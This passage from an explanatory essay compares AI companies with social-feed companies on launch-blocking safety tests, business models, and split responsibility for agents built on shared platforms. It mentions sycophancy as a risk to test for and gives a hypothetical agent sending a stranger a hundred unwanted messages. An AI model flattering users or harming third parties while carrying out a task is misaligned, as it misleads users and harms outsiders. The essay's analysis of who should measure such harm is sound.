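Language-model companies have an advantage over feed companies because they already run tests that can block a launch. OpenAI's safety tests could stop a release in 2025, but they focused on malicious users and severe risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI could add sycophancy to an existing list of tests, whereas a feed company may have to persuade its product teams to accept a veto for the first time. The two kinds of company also make money differently. A chatbot subscriber pays the same fee for one question a day or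 a hundred, and the company pays for the computing power behind each answer, so longer conversations aren't automatically more profitable. That difference may shrink, since OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

Agents can lack a harm metric even when reducing the harm wouldn't reduce engagement, because several companies share responsibility for them. HubSpot, which sells business software, lets customers set up their own agents on its platform using OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot can't foresee every use and that its customers can't inspect the model. If one of those agents sends a stranger a hundred unwanted messages, OpenAI could have tested the model, HubSpot could have tested the platform, and the customer could have checked that the messages were sent, without any of them measuring the harm to the stranger.
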